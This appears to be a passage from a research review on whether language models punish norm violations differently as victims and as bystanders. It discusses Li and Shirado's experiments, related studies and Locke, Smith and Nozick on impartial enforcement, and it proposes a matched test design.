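In all five pairs, the reasoning model punished less often as a victim. As bystanders, the reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Qwen also punished less often, but those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished in all 100 trials, slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The reversed gap was therefore larger in DeepSeek's reasoning model (21 points) than in its counterpart (5 points), and larger in Claude with extended thinking (26 points) than without it (5 points). It was smaller in o1 (55 points) than in GPT-4o (85 points).

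Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning leads models towards individual self-interest. That fits the victim's game, where punishing loses points and earns none back, but it fits the bystander's game less well. There, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking always gave up points to punish, although they had even less to gain. Li and Shirado accept that the effect of reasoning on punishment varies with the game and the model.

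### Two different offences

The larger problem is the difference between the two offences, which the table sets out.

| | Model as victim | Model as bystander |
|---|---|---|
| What the offender did | Kept 50 points instead of giving them to the model | Took points from another participant |
| Loss to the person harmed | 50 | 50 |
| Offender's gain | 100 | 30 |
| Before punishment | Model 50, offender 200 | Model 100, offender 130 |
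| After punishment | Model 44, offender 170 | Model 94, offender 100 |
| Can the offender also punish the model? | Yes | No |

Several of these differences make the violation in the bystander's case look worse. The partner in the victim's game only failed to give, had to decide without knowing whether the model would give anything, and gained 100 points from the model's own gift. The thief chose to make someone else poorer and destroyed 20 points. People tend to see theft as worse than an unfair share, and language models may well make the same distinction because they learn from text written by people.

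The same 30-point punishment cancels the thief's entire gain but leaves the partner with 70 of the 100 points gained. The 6-point fee is 12% of what the victim has left and 6% of what the bystander has. The partner can also punish the model in the same phase, while the thief can't punish anyone. Both prompts describe future interaction as uncertain, so a victim might hold back for fear of starting a feud.

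Other differences should have made the models punish more as victims. The victim is much further behind the offender, so Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion predicts that victims will punish more readily here. Punishing brings the player 24 points closer to the offender in either game, so a victim punishes if being a point behind bothers them at least a quarter as much as losing a point. A bystander compares themselves with two other players, which halves the weight of each comparison, so they punish only if being behind bothers them at least 0.4 to 0.5 times as much as losing a point. The victim's prompt, unlike the bystander's, also calls the second stage a "penalty phase", which hints at punishment. Victims may also expect to meet the same partner again, which would give them a reason to punish as a deterrent.

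The reversed gap therefore counts against inequity aversion as an explanation of these models' choices, but it doesn't show that being a bystander made them more punitive. GPT-4o may have punished the thief 98 times and the partner 13 times because it treated theft as wrong and keeping one's own points as allowed. If so, it might have punished the thief just as often if it had been the victim.

The victim's prompt also states that the model gave 50 points, even if it would not have chosen to. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, which has a similar structure, o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 3 and DeepSeek-R1 in none. Human victims in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment made their own choices, and those who defected punished less. But a model's tendency to defect can't be the main reason for the models' results, because GPT-4o cooperated 95 times but rarely punished, while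 DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated and punished 79 times.

Li and Shirado adapted these games from human experiments but changed them to suit language models, and no people played the changed versions. People who read the same two prompts might also punish the thief more often than the partner, in which case the reversal would not be a difference between models and people.

A matched version would need only small changes. The participant who takes points could take them from the model instead of from someone else, and the experimenter could then give the model 50 points to bring it back to 100. The offence, the fee and the difference in points between the model and the thief would be the same whether the model was the victim or a bystander.

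### Models as bystanders

Other researchers have tested models in only one role, which can't measure the gap but helps to show what might affect it. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 1,017 Chinese adults as bystanders in a dictator game. They ran each model once with each participant's profile, which included age, gender and scores on psychological tests. The dictator divided 30 points and kept between 15 and 20. The bystander had 10 points and could pay a fee, which varied by round, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero.

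The models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped once the dictator kept 16 points instead of 15, and then stayed high. The fee also influenced the models less. GPT-3.5, the oldest of them, even punished more when the fee was higher. Liu and colleagues compare this behaviour to a learned rule that any unfairness deserves punishment.

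A model that follows such a rule might punish equally in both roles, because the rule doesn't depend on who was harmed. But Liu and colleagues never tested a model as the victim. Their finding also fits Li and Shirado's bystander results better than the victim results, in which GPT-4o and o1 usually did not punish a selfish partner.

Liu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how strongly, before deciding whether to punish. In a second study, they left these questions out for comparison. Being asked about emotion increased punishment more in three of the models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. People punished less after a maths problem with the same answer format than after the emotion questions, so the extra task alone did not explain the effect.

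Liu and colleagues call this causal evidence that models use something like emotion to decide. The experiment shows only that the questions changed the models' choices. A question about feelings just after an unfair division may suggest that the division is upsetting and that a reaction is appropriate. A model could respond to that suggestion without having any emotional state. Researchers studying the gap should ask about emotion in both roles or in neither, because asking only bystanders could by itself produce a reversed gap.

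In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that models punish as bystanders and respond to both the unfairness of a division and the fee for punishing. An earlier version, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), compared five models with 54 people and found that the models differed. DeepSeek-V3 punished most consistently, largely regardless of the fee. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average, but more often than people when the division was very unfair. Qwen-2.5 rarely punished, and neither unfairness nor the fee made much difference.

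These results are not independent of Liu and colleagues', because two researchers worked on both studies and the games are nearly identical. But they show that models do not always punish at high rates as bystanders. GPT-4o punished at roughly the human rate in this study but in 98% of trials in Li and Shirado's theft game, so how often a single model punishes depends heavily on the offence and the prompt.

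Being observed may also affect punishment. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that simulated bystanders punished 16 percentage points less often when their decision was private, and attributed the difference to concern for reputation. Li and Shirado's prompts don't specify whether other people will learn what the model did. If a model responds as if it has an audience when it judges a theft between strangers, but not when it deals with a partner alone, that could make it punish more as a bystander.

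Models may also mispredict how human observers react. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, had 871 people and six models predict how others would react to 450 everyday norm violations. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. People expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of cases, and strangers in 60%. The models predicted too much disapproval and punishment, and their predictions matched people's less well the more distant the observer was from the offender.

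A model that plays a bystander by doing what it predicts a person would do might therefore punish too often. This is only a possible explanation, because Rai and colleagues asked the models to predict what other people would do, not to make their own decisions. The sanctions included gossip and avoidance as well as confrontation, and none had any downside for the model. The three commercial models also moved towards predicting inaction when the observer was a stranger, so the strength of the bias varies between models.

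### Models as victims

Most of the evidence on models as victims comes from the ultimatum game. Li and Shirado asked their ten models for the smallest offer out of 100 points that they would accept. The averages ranged from 7 for o1 to 28 for Qwen3-30B without extended thinking. Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o had similar minimums, about 9 and 10 points, but in the other game where the model was the victim, Gemini-2.0-Flash punished every partner who gave nothing and GPT-4o almost never did. Models with similar minimums in the ultimatum game can therefore behave in opposite ways in another game, which is a further reason not to treat a model's score in a single game as a measure of its attitude to being wronged.

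Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. Each model sometimes decided for itself and sometimes advised a person who had received the offer. The table shows the smallest share each model would accept on average, and how much that share changed when the model advised a person.

| Model | Smallest acceptable share | Change when advising a person (percentage points) |
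|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.0% | −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 11.8% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 16.5% | −11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36.3% | +29.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 46.7% | −3.3 |

GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, however large the sum, while Mistral would insist on nearly half. Victims' punishment therefore varies between models at least as much as bystanders' does. If GPT-5 mini punished at all as a bystander, it would reverse the gap by punishing more in that role than as a victim, but no published study seems to have tested this.

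Five of the six models set a lower minimum for a person than for themselves, so they were less willing to give up a person's money than their own to punish an unfair offer. Italian volunteers in the experiment by Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues were about equally ready to reject an offer for themselves and for someone else. The comparison is loose because a model advising a person is neither a victim nor a bystander. Araujo and Uhlig also worded the two questions differently, asking what share a person "should" accept but what share the model "would" accept. The larger Llama model's average also combines two different results, since it lowered its minimum when the offer came from another AI but hardly changed it when the offer came from a human.

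Emotion also affects models in the victim's role. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 rejected more unfair ultimatum offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do. Liu and colleagues found that emotion questions increased bystanders' punishment. Because the two studies used different models and methods, we can't tell from them whether emotion affects one role more than the other, as the anger account of the gap would require.

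Group members who punish each other in a public goods game are also victims. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models in such games. In the median model, at least one agent spent points on punishment in 97% of runs, and spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished.

The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Teo (2026) notes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the opportunity to punish usually raises contributions in experiments with people. Punishment might have discouraged the models from contributing, or falling contributions might have provoked more punishment. In either case, many models will pay to punish members of their own group, so GPT-4o's leniency towards a selfish partner is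 not a general feature of language models as victims.

### Agents that learn from rewards

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward, rather than learning about norms from human writing. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, had groups of five such agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, players could punish their own partners in some groups, uninvolved agents could punish the players in others, and both could punish in the rest.

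An agent that punished lost 10 units of reward and its target lost 3, but the researchers gave the punisher a bonus if the target was a defector. When the bonus was 7, punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3, and no group learned to punish or to cooperate. When it was 12, punishing a defector meant a net gain of 2, and every group learned to cooperate. So these agents never learned costly punishment. They punished only when it brought a net gain, which was the same for victims and bystanders.

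In groups where agents could punish in both roles, they punished equally often as victims and as bystanders. Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute this to the use of a single neural network for both kinds of decision. The network's only input was the two players' last actions, and the bonus didn't depend on whether the punisher had been harmed. Because the missing gap is a consequence of this design, it doesn't show that agents with separate networks would also learn to treat the two roles alike.

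Groups with only one kind of punisher did differ. Where only partners could punish, agents at first often punished cooperators. Defection stayed common for a long time, which gave them plenty of practice at punishing defectors for profit, and they eventually stopped punishing cooperators. Where only uninvolved agents could punish, cooperation spread sooner, but the agents went on punishing some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that, once cooperation had spread, these agents met too few defectors to learn the difference properly.

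By the end of training, groups with uninvolved punishers punished more than groups whose partners punished each other, which is a reversed gap on a simple count. But the extra punishment came from continuing to punish cooperators, not from a greater willingness to enforce the norm. It resulted from each group's particular combination of rewards and experience, and different rewards could produce a gap in either direction. If the researchers had given only victims a bonus of 12, for example, victims would have had a reason to learn to punish and bystanders would not.

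### No matched test of newer models

No experiment seems to have tested a language model released in 2026 as both victim and bystander, even for different offences. The ten models that Li and Shirado tested are all old by now. OpenAI released the two that account for most of the average reversal, GPT-4o and o1, in May and December 2024.

Results from old models may not carry over to their successors. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found large changes in cooperation between generations. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but over a similar period it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The direction of the change is therefore hard to predict, and these cooperation figures don't show whether punishment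 changed as much.

The way researchers set up a game can affect a model's behaviour as much as the model's age does. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but in no more than 18.5% of games in any round of Affonso's. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner and left it uncertain whether the players would meet again. Affonso gave the options neutral labels, listed the payoffs and announced ten rounds. Teo varied the settings of a single family of models and found that even additional training to follow instructions changed how much a model contributed in the first round of a public goods game. A new experiment on the gap would therefore need to test current models with several wordings of each game, using the same offence whether the model is the victim or a bystander.

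## What would a missing or reversed gap show about impartial enforcement?

Suppose a current language model is the victim of a theft in one game and a bystander to the same theft in another, and it punishes equally often in both. People usually punish more when they are the victims. The model's lack of a victim-bystander gap would not be enough to show that it enforces norms impartially, because the gap measures only part of what impartial enforcement requires.

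### Three requirements

An agent enforces a norm impartially if its punishment depends on what the offender did, not on who is involved. Role invariance means responding the same way to a violation whether one is its victim or a bystander. Sensitivity to gravity means punishing worse violations more and not punishing people who have done nothing wrong. Indifference to identity means responding the same way no matter which other people are the offender and the victim.

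Let P(g, o, v) be the average fine an agent imposes when offender o commits a violation of gravity g against victim v. The agent is role-invariant if P(g, o, itself) equals P(g, o, a stranger). It is sensitive to gravity if P is zero when g is zero and rises with g. It is indifferent to identity if P stays the same when one stranger replaces another as offender or victim.

An agent can meet some of these requirements without the others. A player who fines everyone 30 points, whatever they did, is role-invariant and indifferent to identity but not sensitive to gravity. A judge who punishes thefts from himself and from strangers equally, but gives his friends lighter sentences, is role-invariant without being indifferent to identity.

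The definition covers behaviour, not motives, and leaves open whether the norm deserves to be enforced. Li and Shirado point out that punishment can perpetuate harm when the norms are bad. For example, an official who fines everyone for refusing to pay a bribe is impartial under this definition.

### Locke, Smith and Nozick

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), John Locke argues that without a government, everyone, including bystanders, would have the right to punish anyone who broke the law of nature, which forbids harming others. The punishment would have to be calm and proportionate, just severe enough to leave the offender worse off for committing the offence and to deter others.

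Locke expects people to be bad at impartial enforcement. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he writes that passion and revenge carry people "too far, and with too much heat, in their own cases", while negligence makes them too lenient in other people's. His remedy is a settled law and a judge with no interest in the dispute. The law must also be the same for rich and poor, which is a form of indifference to identity.

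Locke thus described the victim-bystander gap three centuries before Fehr and Fischbacher measured it. Since he blames both victims and bystanders, the gap alone can't show who is at fault. If victims fine a thief 30 points and bystanders fine him 10, the right fine could be 10, 30 or something in between. If victims became as negligent as bystanders, the gap would close, but thieves would still be punished too lightly.

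Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), sets the standard closer to the bystander's view. He thinks resentment is proper only at a strength a spectator can share. A spectator resents an injury less than the victim does, partly because feelings on another's behalf are weaker and partly because the spectator also sympathizes with the offender. Victims should therefore restrain their resentment and consider what a "cool and impartial spectator" would feel.

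This spectator can be imaginary. In a passage reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, Smith describes people judging their own conduct by imagining how a fair judge would see it. Real bystanders may envy the offender or be too lazy to act, so an agent that punishes wrongs against itself as much as a real bystander would has not necessarily met Smith's standard.

Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), lists five differences between retribution and revenge. Most of them correspond to a requirement of impartial enforcement.

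| Retribution | Revenge | Related requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a wrong | May respond to a harm or slight that was not a wrong | Sensitivity to gravity |
| Has a limit set by the seriousness of the wrong | Has no built-in limit | Sensitivity to gravity |
| Needs no personal tie to the victim | Is for harm to oneself or one's own group | Role invariance and indifference to identity |
| Commits the punisher to general principles for similar cases | Carries no such commitment | All three |
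| Involves no emotion, or pleasure at justice being done | Involves pleasure in the offender's suffering | None |

Brian Rosebury finds most of this account convincing in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, but rejects the claim about pleasure. He imagines a murdered child's parent who wants the murderer's life to end but takes no pleasure in ending it. Researchers can test for impartial enforcement without settling this dispute, because the test doesn't depend on what the punisher feels. They can therefore run it on a language model without deciding whether the model has emotions.

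### From "no gap" to "impartial"

The argument from a missing gap to impartial enforcement needs four premises:

1. The agent punished equally as a victim and as a bystander.
2. The two cases differed only in the agent's role.
3. The agent would also punish equally for other violations, at other fees and in other wordings.
4. Its punishment depends on the gravity of the violation and not on who the offender and victim are.

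Equal punishment is hard to establish with few trials. If a model punishes in 80 of 100 trials in each role, the true difference could still be about 11 percentage points in either direction. With 500 trials per role, the uncertainty falls to about 5 points. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and collect enough answers to rule it out. They also need to measure how severe the punishment is, since people sometimes punish equally often in both roles but more severely as victims.

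If the victim and bystander cases differ in anything besides role, that other difference can cancel out the effect of role. For example, a model might punish theft 20 percentage points more often than a failure to give, and harm to itself 20 points more often than harm to a stranger. It would then punish equally often as the victim of a failure to give and as a bystander to a theft. The offences in Li and Shirado's two games differ in this way, so the models that showed no gap there may still punish differently as victims than as bystanders.

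Opposite gaps can also cancel out in an average. If a model punishes 20 percentage points more often as a victim in half of the wordings and 20 points less often in the other half, its average gap is zero, even though it is not role-invariant in any of them.

Comparing victims' and bystanders' responses to one offence does not test the role of either gravity or identity, so the premise about them needs separate evidence. The absence of a gap is therefore necessary for impartial enforcement but not sufficient. A clear gap in either direction, in a well-matched test, is enough to show that an agent is not impartial.

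### Other explanations of a missing gap

An agent that always or never punishes has no gap. Experimenters can identify one that always punishes by adding rounds in which nobody does anything wrong, since it will fine innocent players too. A low fee for punishing can also hide a gap in an agent that spares the innocent, so experimenters should raise the fee as well. An impartial agent would stop punishing at the same fee whether it was the victim or a bystander.

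A model may also treat the roles alike because it has no stake in the points. People in these experiments keep real money, while a language model's points are usually only numbers in a text. If losing 50 points means nothing to the model, it has no reason to respond differently when the loss is its own. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that the fee influenced models less than people.

Locke wanted judges who had nothing to gain from a dispute, so having no stake may be an advantage in an agent that settles other people's quarrels. But how an agent behaves without a stake doesn't show how it will behave when it has something to lose. Experimenters could test this by giving the agent a task after the game and letting it spend each remaining point on a database search it needs for the task. An impartial agent would still punish equally as victim and as bystander. If a gap appeared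 only when the points were useful, the agent would have seemed impartial because it had nothing at stake.

The gap could also disappear because the model recognizes the game and repeats published findings, even though the best-known finding is that victims punish more. Most victims and most bystanders punished the defector in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, so a model that always gave the most common human answer would punish in 100% of trials in both roles.

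Experimenters can test whether a model is repeating a remembered result by disguising the game. They might replace the player who takes points with a member of a shared workshop who uses another member's booked time on a machine, and choose a fee and fine that no well-known study has used. An impartial agent should treat the roles equally in the unfamiliar story too, but a model relying on memory might not.

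### Other explanations of a reversed gap

An agent with a genuinely reversed gap is partial against itself, so it is not an impartial enforcer. But the design of the game can also produce a reversal, in which case the agent may still be impartial.

Training might produce a genuine reversal, in which a model punishes a violation less as the victim than as a bystander. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, which may also teach them not to press their own claims. Experimenters can check this by varying the victim. A self-effacing model would be lenient when someone steals from it, but not when someone steals from its user or from another AI system. If it were equally lenient about thefts from any AI system, it would instead be giving less weight to harm to AI systems, which violates indifference to identity.

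A model may also interpret the bystander's prompt as a request to judge. Li and Shirado's prompt could have had this effect because it described the robbed participant as passive and gave the model nothing else to do in the game. In the victim's game, the model was one of two players and might have treated punishment as strategy.

To test this, experimenters could give the model the same options besides punishment in both roles and mention the offence only as one event among several. If the model then punished no more as a bystander than as a victim, the original prompt probably caused the reversal. A self-effacing model would still punish less as the victim.

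A simpler explanation is that the offences differ, as they did in Li and Shirado's games. Li and Shirado tested only two of the four combinations of role and offence. Testing the other two, with the model as the victim of the theft and as a bystander to the failure to give, would show whether it responds to the role or to the offence.

### Is a gap a fault?

Victims can have legitimate reasons to punish more than bystanders do. A victim may know more about the offence, for instance that the thief ignored two requests to return the money. An impartial bystander who knew the same facts would punish just as much, so this reason can justify a gap in everyday life but not in an experiment where both roles know the same things.

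Victims also have a right to reparation that bystanders lack. Locke distinguishes it from the right to punish, which everybody has. In his account, a magistrate may pardon the offender for the public good but can't waive what the offender owes the victim. The right to reparation justifies a victim in demanding the money back, but it doesn't obviously justify a larger fine, because in most of these games the victim receives none of the fine.

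The better argument for punishing harm to oneself is that it protects the victim. Smith thinks small offences are best ignored, but people who submit to serious ones earn contempt and invite further insults. An agent that never responds to harm could attract offenders in the same way. The problem could be worse for a language model than for a person, because someone who finds the weakness in one copy can exploit it in every other copy.

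One of Li and Shirado's experiments suggests how this might happen. Groups of four models played ten rounds in which each could contribute 100 points to a common pot or keep them. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a lone contributor ended a round with 50 points and each of the others with 150. GPT-4o usually contributed at first, and o1 usually didn't. In mixed groups, o1 earned more, at least in the early rounds, by sharing in GPT-4o's contributions.

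GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. An agent can therefore respond to exploitation without imposing fines. But withholding contributions also hurts members who are still contributing, whereas a fine can be aimed at the offender alone. The models had no way to punish each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether punishment would have protected GPT-4o better.

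Punishing more harshly in one's own cause can also lead to a feud, because the other side may do the same. Suppose two agents each overestimate harm to themselves by 20% and answer every loss with a fine they consider equal to it. A loss of 10 points leads to a fine of 12, then one of 14.4, and the tenth fine is about 62. If both agents judged their losses accurately, every fine would be 10. Smith's advice to consult an impartial spectator and Locke's preference for an outside judge are both ways to prevent such a feud.

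A reversed gap may even be admirable. Smith observes that other people usually resent an injury more when the victim bears it patiently, provided the patience doesn't come from fear or lack of spirit. Victims can also forgive what an offender owes them, while bystanders have no right to forgive it on the victim's behalf. Someone who forgives thefts from herself but insists on punishing thefts from others is not role-invariant, yet few people would call her unfair. Heffner and FeldmanHall's participants also admired a lenient shop owner and a strict judge.

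Punishing more harshly when one is the victim is therefore harder to defend than punishing more leniently, at least where the victim can seek repayment separately. But the case for leniency assumes that the loss is the victim's own, and when the victim is an AI agent, the loss is often someone else's.

### When the agent acts for a user

Suppose an agent books a holiday flat for its user and pays a €40 deposit, but the flat doesn't exist and the seller keeps the money. The agent seems to be in the victim's role because it dealt with the seller, but the user lost the €40. The agent can ask for the money back. It can also spend €5 of the user's money on a complaint, after which the booking site will fine the seller €15.

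On Locke's account, only the user can waive the claim to the €40. An agent that lets the matter drop because it has learned not to press its own claims is giving away the user's money. The complaint is different because it costs the user €5 and recovers nothing. The user might reasonably want the agent to complain, or might prefer to keep the €5.

A reversed gap would serve this user badly, because the agent would be reluctant to complain about the €40 but more willing to spend the user's money complaining about a seller who had cheated a stranger. Experiments in which a model loses its own points can't show whether it would behave this way with a user's money. Araujo and Uhlig's comparison is closer, and most of their models set a lower minimum offer when advising a person than when deciding for themselves. But they didn't test thefts or offences against strangers.

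Role invariance may be the wrong standard for a booking agent. The agent acts for its user as a lawyer acts for a client, so it is doing its job when it puts the user's losses before a stranger's, as long as it doesn't exaggerate the offence or demand more than the seller owes. The same preference would be a serious fault if the booking site used the model to decide complaints, because people expect a judge to be impartial.

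### A test that could tell agents apart

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett and colleagues used a trust game that matched the number of players and their payoffs across the roles, which makes it a good starting point. A test for language models could match them by using a theft and a piece of bad luck. Three players start with 100 points each. The offender takes 30 from one of the other two, and a random draw removes 30 from the third.

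| | Agent as victim | Agent as bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Offender takes 30 points from | The agent | The other player |
| Random draw removes 30 points from | The other player | The agent |
| Agent's points | 70 | 70 |
| Offender's points | 130 | 130 |
| Other player's points | 70 | 70 |

The agent can then pay a fee to take 60 points from the offender. It has the same number of points, the same options and the same point gap with the offender in both roles, so it can't punish more in one role merely because it has fewer points or is further behind.

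The experimenters would also vary the amount stolen, using 10, 30 and 50 points. An impartial agent only has to punish the theft of 50 points more than the theft of 10, so the experimenters don't need to know how large a fine each theft deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) explains that some theorists doubt we can say more than the most general things about proportionate punishment.

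In some games, a computer would move the points to the player in the offender's role, who would have no say in it. According to the encyclopedia, the clearest cases for punishment are intentional or knowing violations of important rights, and punishing the innocent is impermissible. An agent that fines this player as often as it fines a thief is responding to unequal payoffs, not to a wrong.

Half of the games would let the agent have the experimenters repay the victim, at no cost to anyone, and still fine the offender. The two roles can't match perfectly in these games, because the agent receives the money as a victim but not as a bystander, so the main comparison should come from the games without this option. The games with it would show whether repayment changes the gap. If an agent fined 60% of thieves as a victim and 40% as a bystander without repayment, but 40% in both roles after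 repayment, its extra punishment as a victim was probably a response to the uncompensated loss.

Before the main test, the experimenters would try several fees and choose one at which the agent fines the thief in roughly half of the games, averaged over both roles. This leaves room for the rate to be higher in either role. They should also randomize the order of the answers, as Li and Shirado recommend. A second version should let the agent choose the size of the fine, in case it punishes equally often in both roles but more severely in one.

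The game has 24 versions, which combine two roles, three amounts, deliberate or accidental harm, and compensation or no compensation. With 500 answers to each version, spread over 50 wordings, the experimenters would need 12,000 answers. For rates near 50%, this would measure the gap between the two roles to within about six percentage points for each combination of the other factors, or less precisely if the answers differed a lot between wordings.

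The table gives invented results for three agents in games without compensation. It includes an extra game in which the offender robs the agent's user. An "indifferent" agent punishes half of the time, whatever happened.

| What happened | Role | Impartial | Indifferent | Self-effacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender takes 10 points | Victim | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| | Bystander | 25% | 50% | 25% |
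| Offender takes 30 points | Victim | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| | Bystander | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Offender takes 50 points | Victim | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| | Bystander | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Computer moves 30 points | Victim | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| | Bystander | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Offender takes 30 points from the agent's user | Acting for the user | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An experiment that used only the theft of 30 points couldn't distinguish the impartial agent from the indifferent one. Averaging over the three thefts wouldn't distinguish them either, since both would still punish 50% of the time in each role. They differ in how they respond to smaller and larger thefts, and to a player who did nothing wrong.

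When it is a bystander, the self-effacing agent is as sensitive to the seriousness of a theft as the impartial agent. Its reversed gap grows from 15 points for the smallest theft to 45 for the largest, and it protects its user as readily as it protects a stranger. A thief who takes 30 points from a stranger in front of this agent loses an average of 30 in fines and so gains nothing, but a thief who takes 30 points from the agent itself loses only 12 on average and keeps 18. An exploiter would look for this weakness.

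A model that treats the bystander's prompt as a request for a verdict could produce the same results, including those for the user, if it also treats offences against its user as matters it should judge. The version that gives both roles other things to do would help distinguish this model from a self-effacing one.

None of these games tests whether the agent treats strangers the same regardless of who they are. An agent could match the impartial column exactly and still punish people more than AI systems for the same theft. To test for this, the experimenters would keep the agent as a bystander and change only the other two players, for example by making the thief a person in some games and an AI system in others, then doing the same with the victim.
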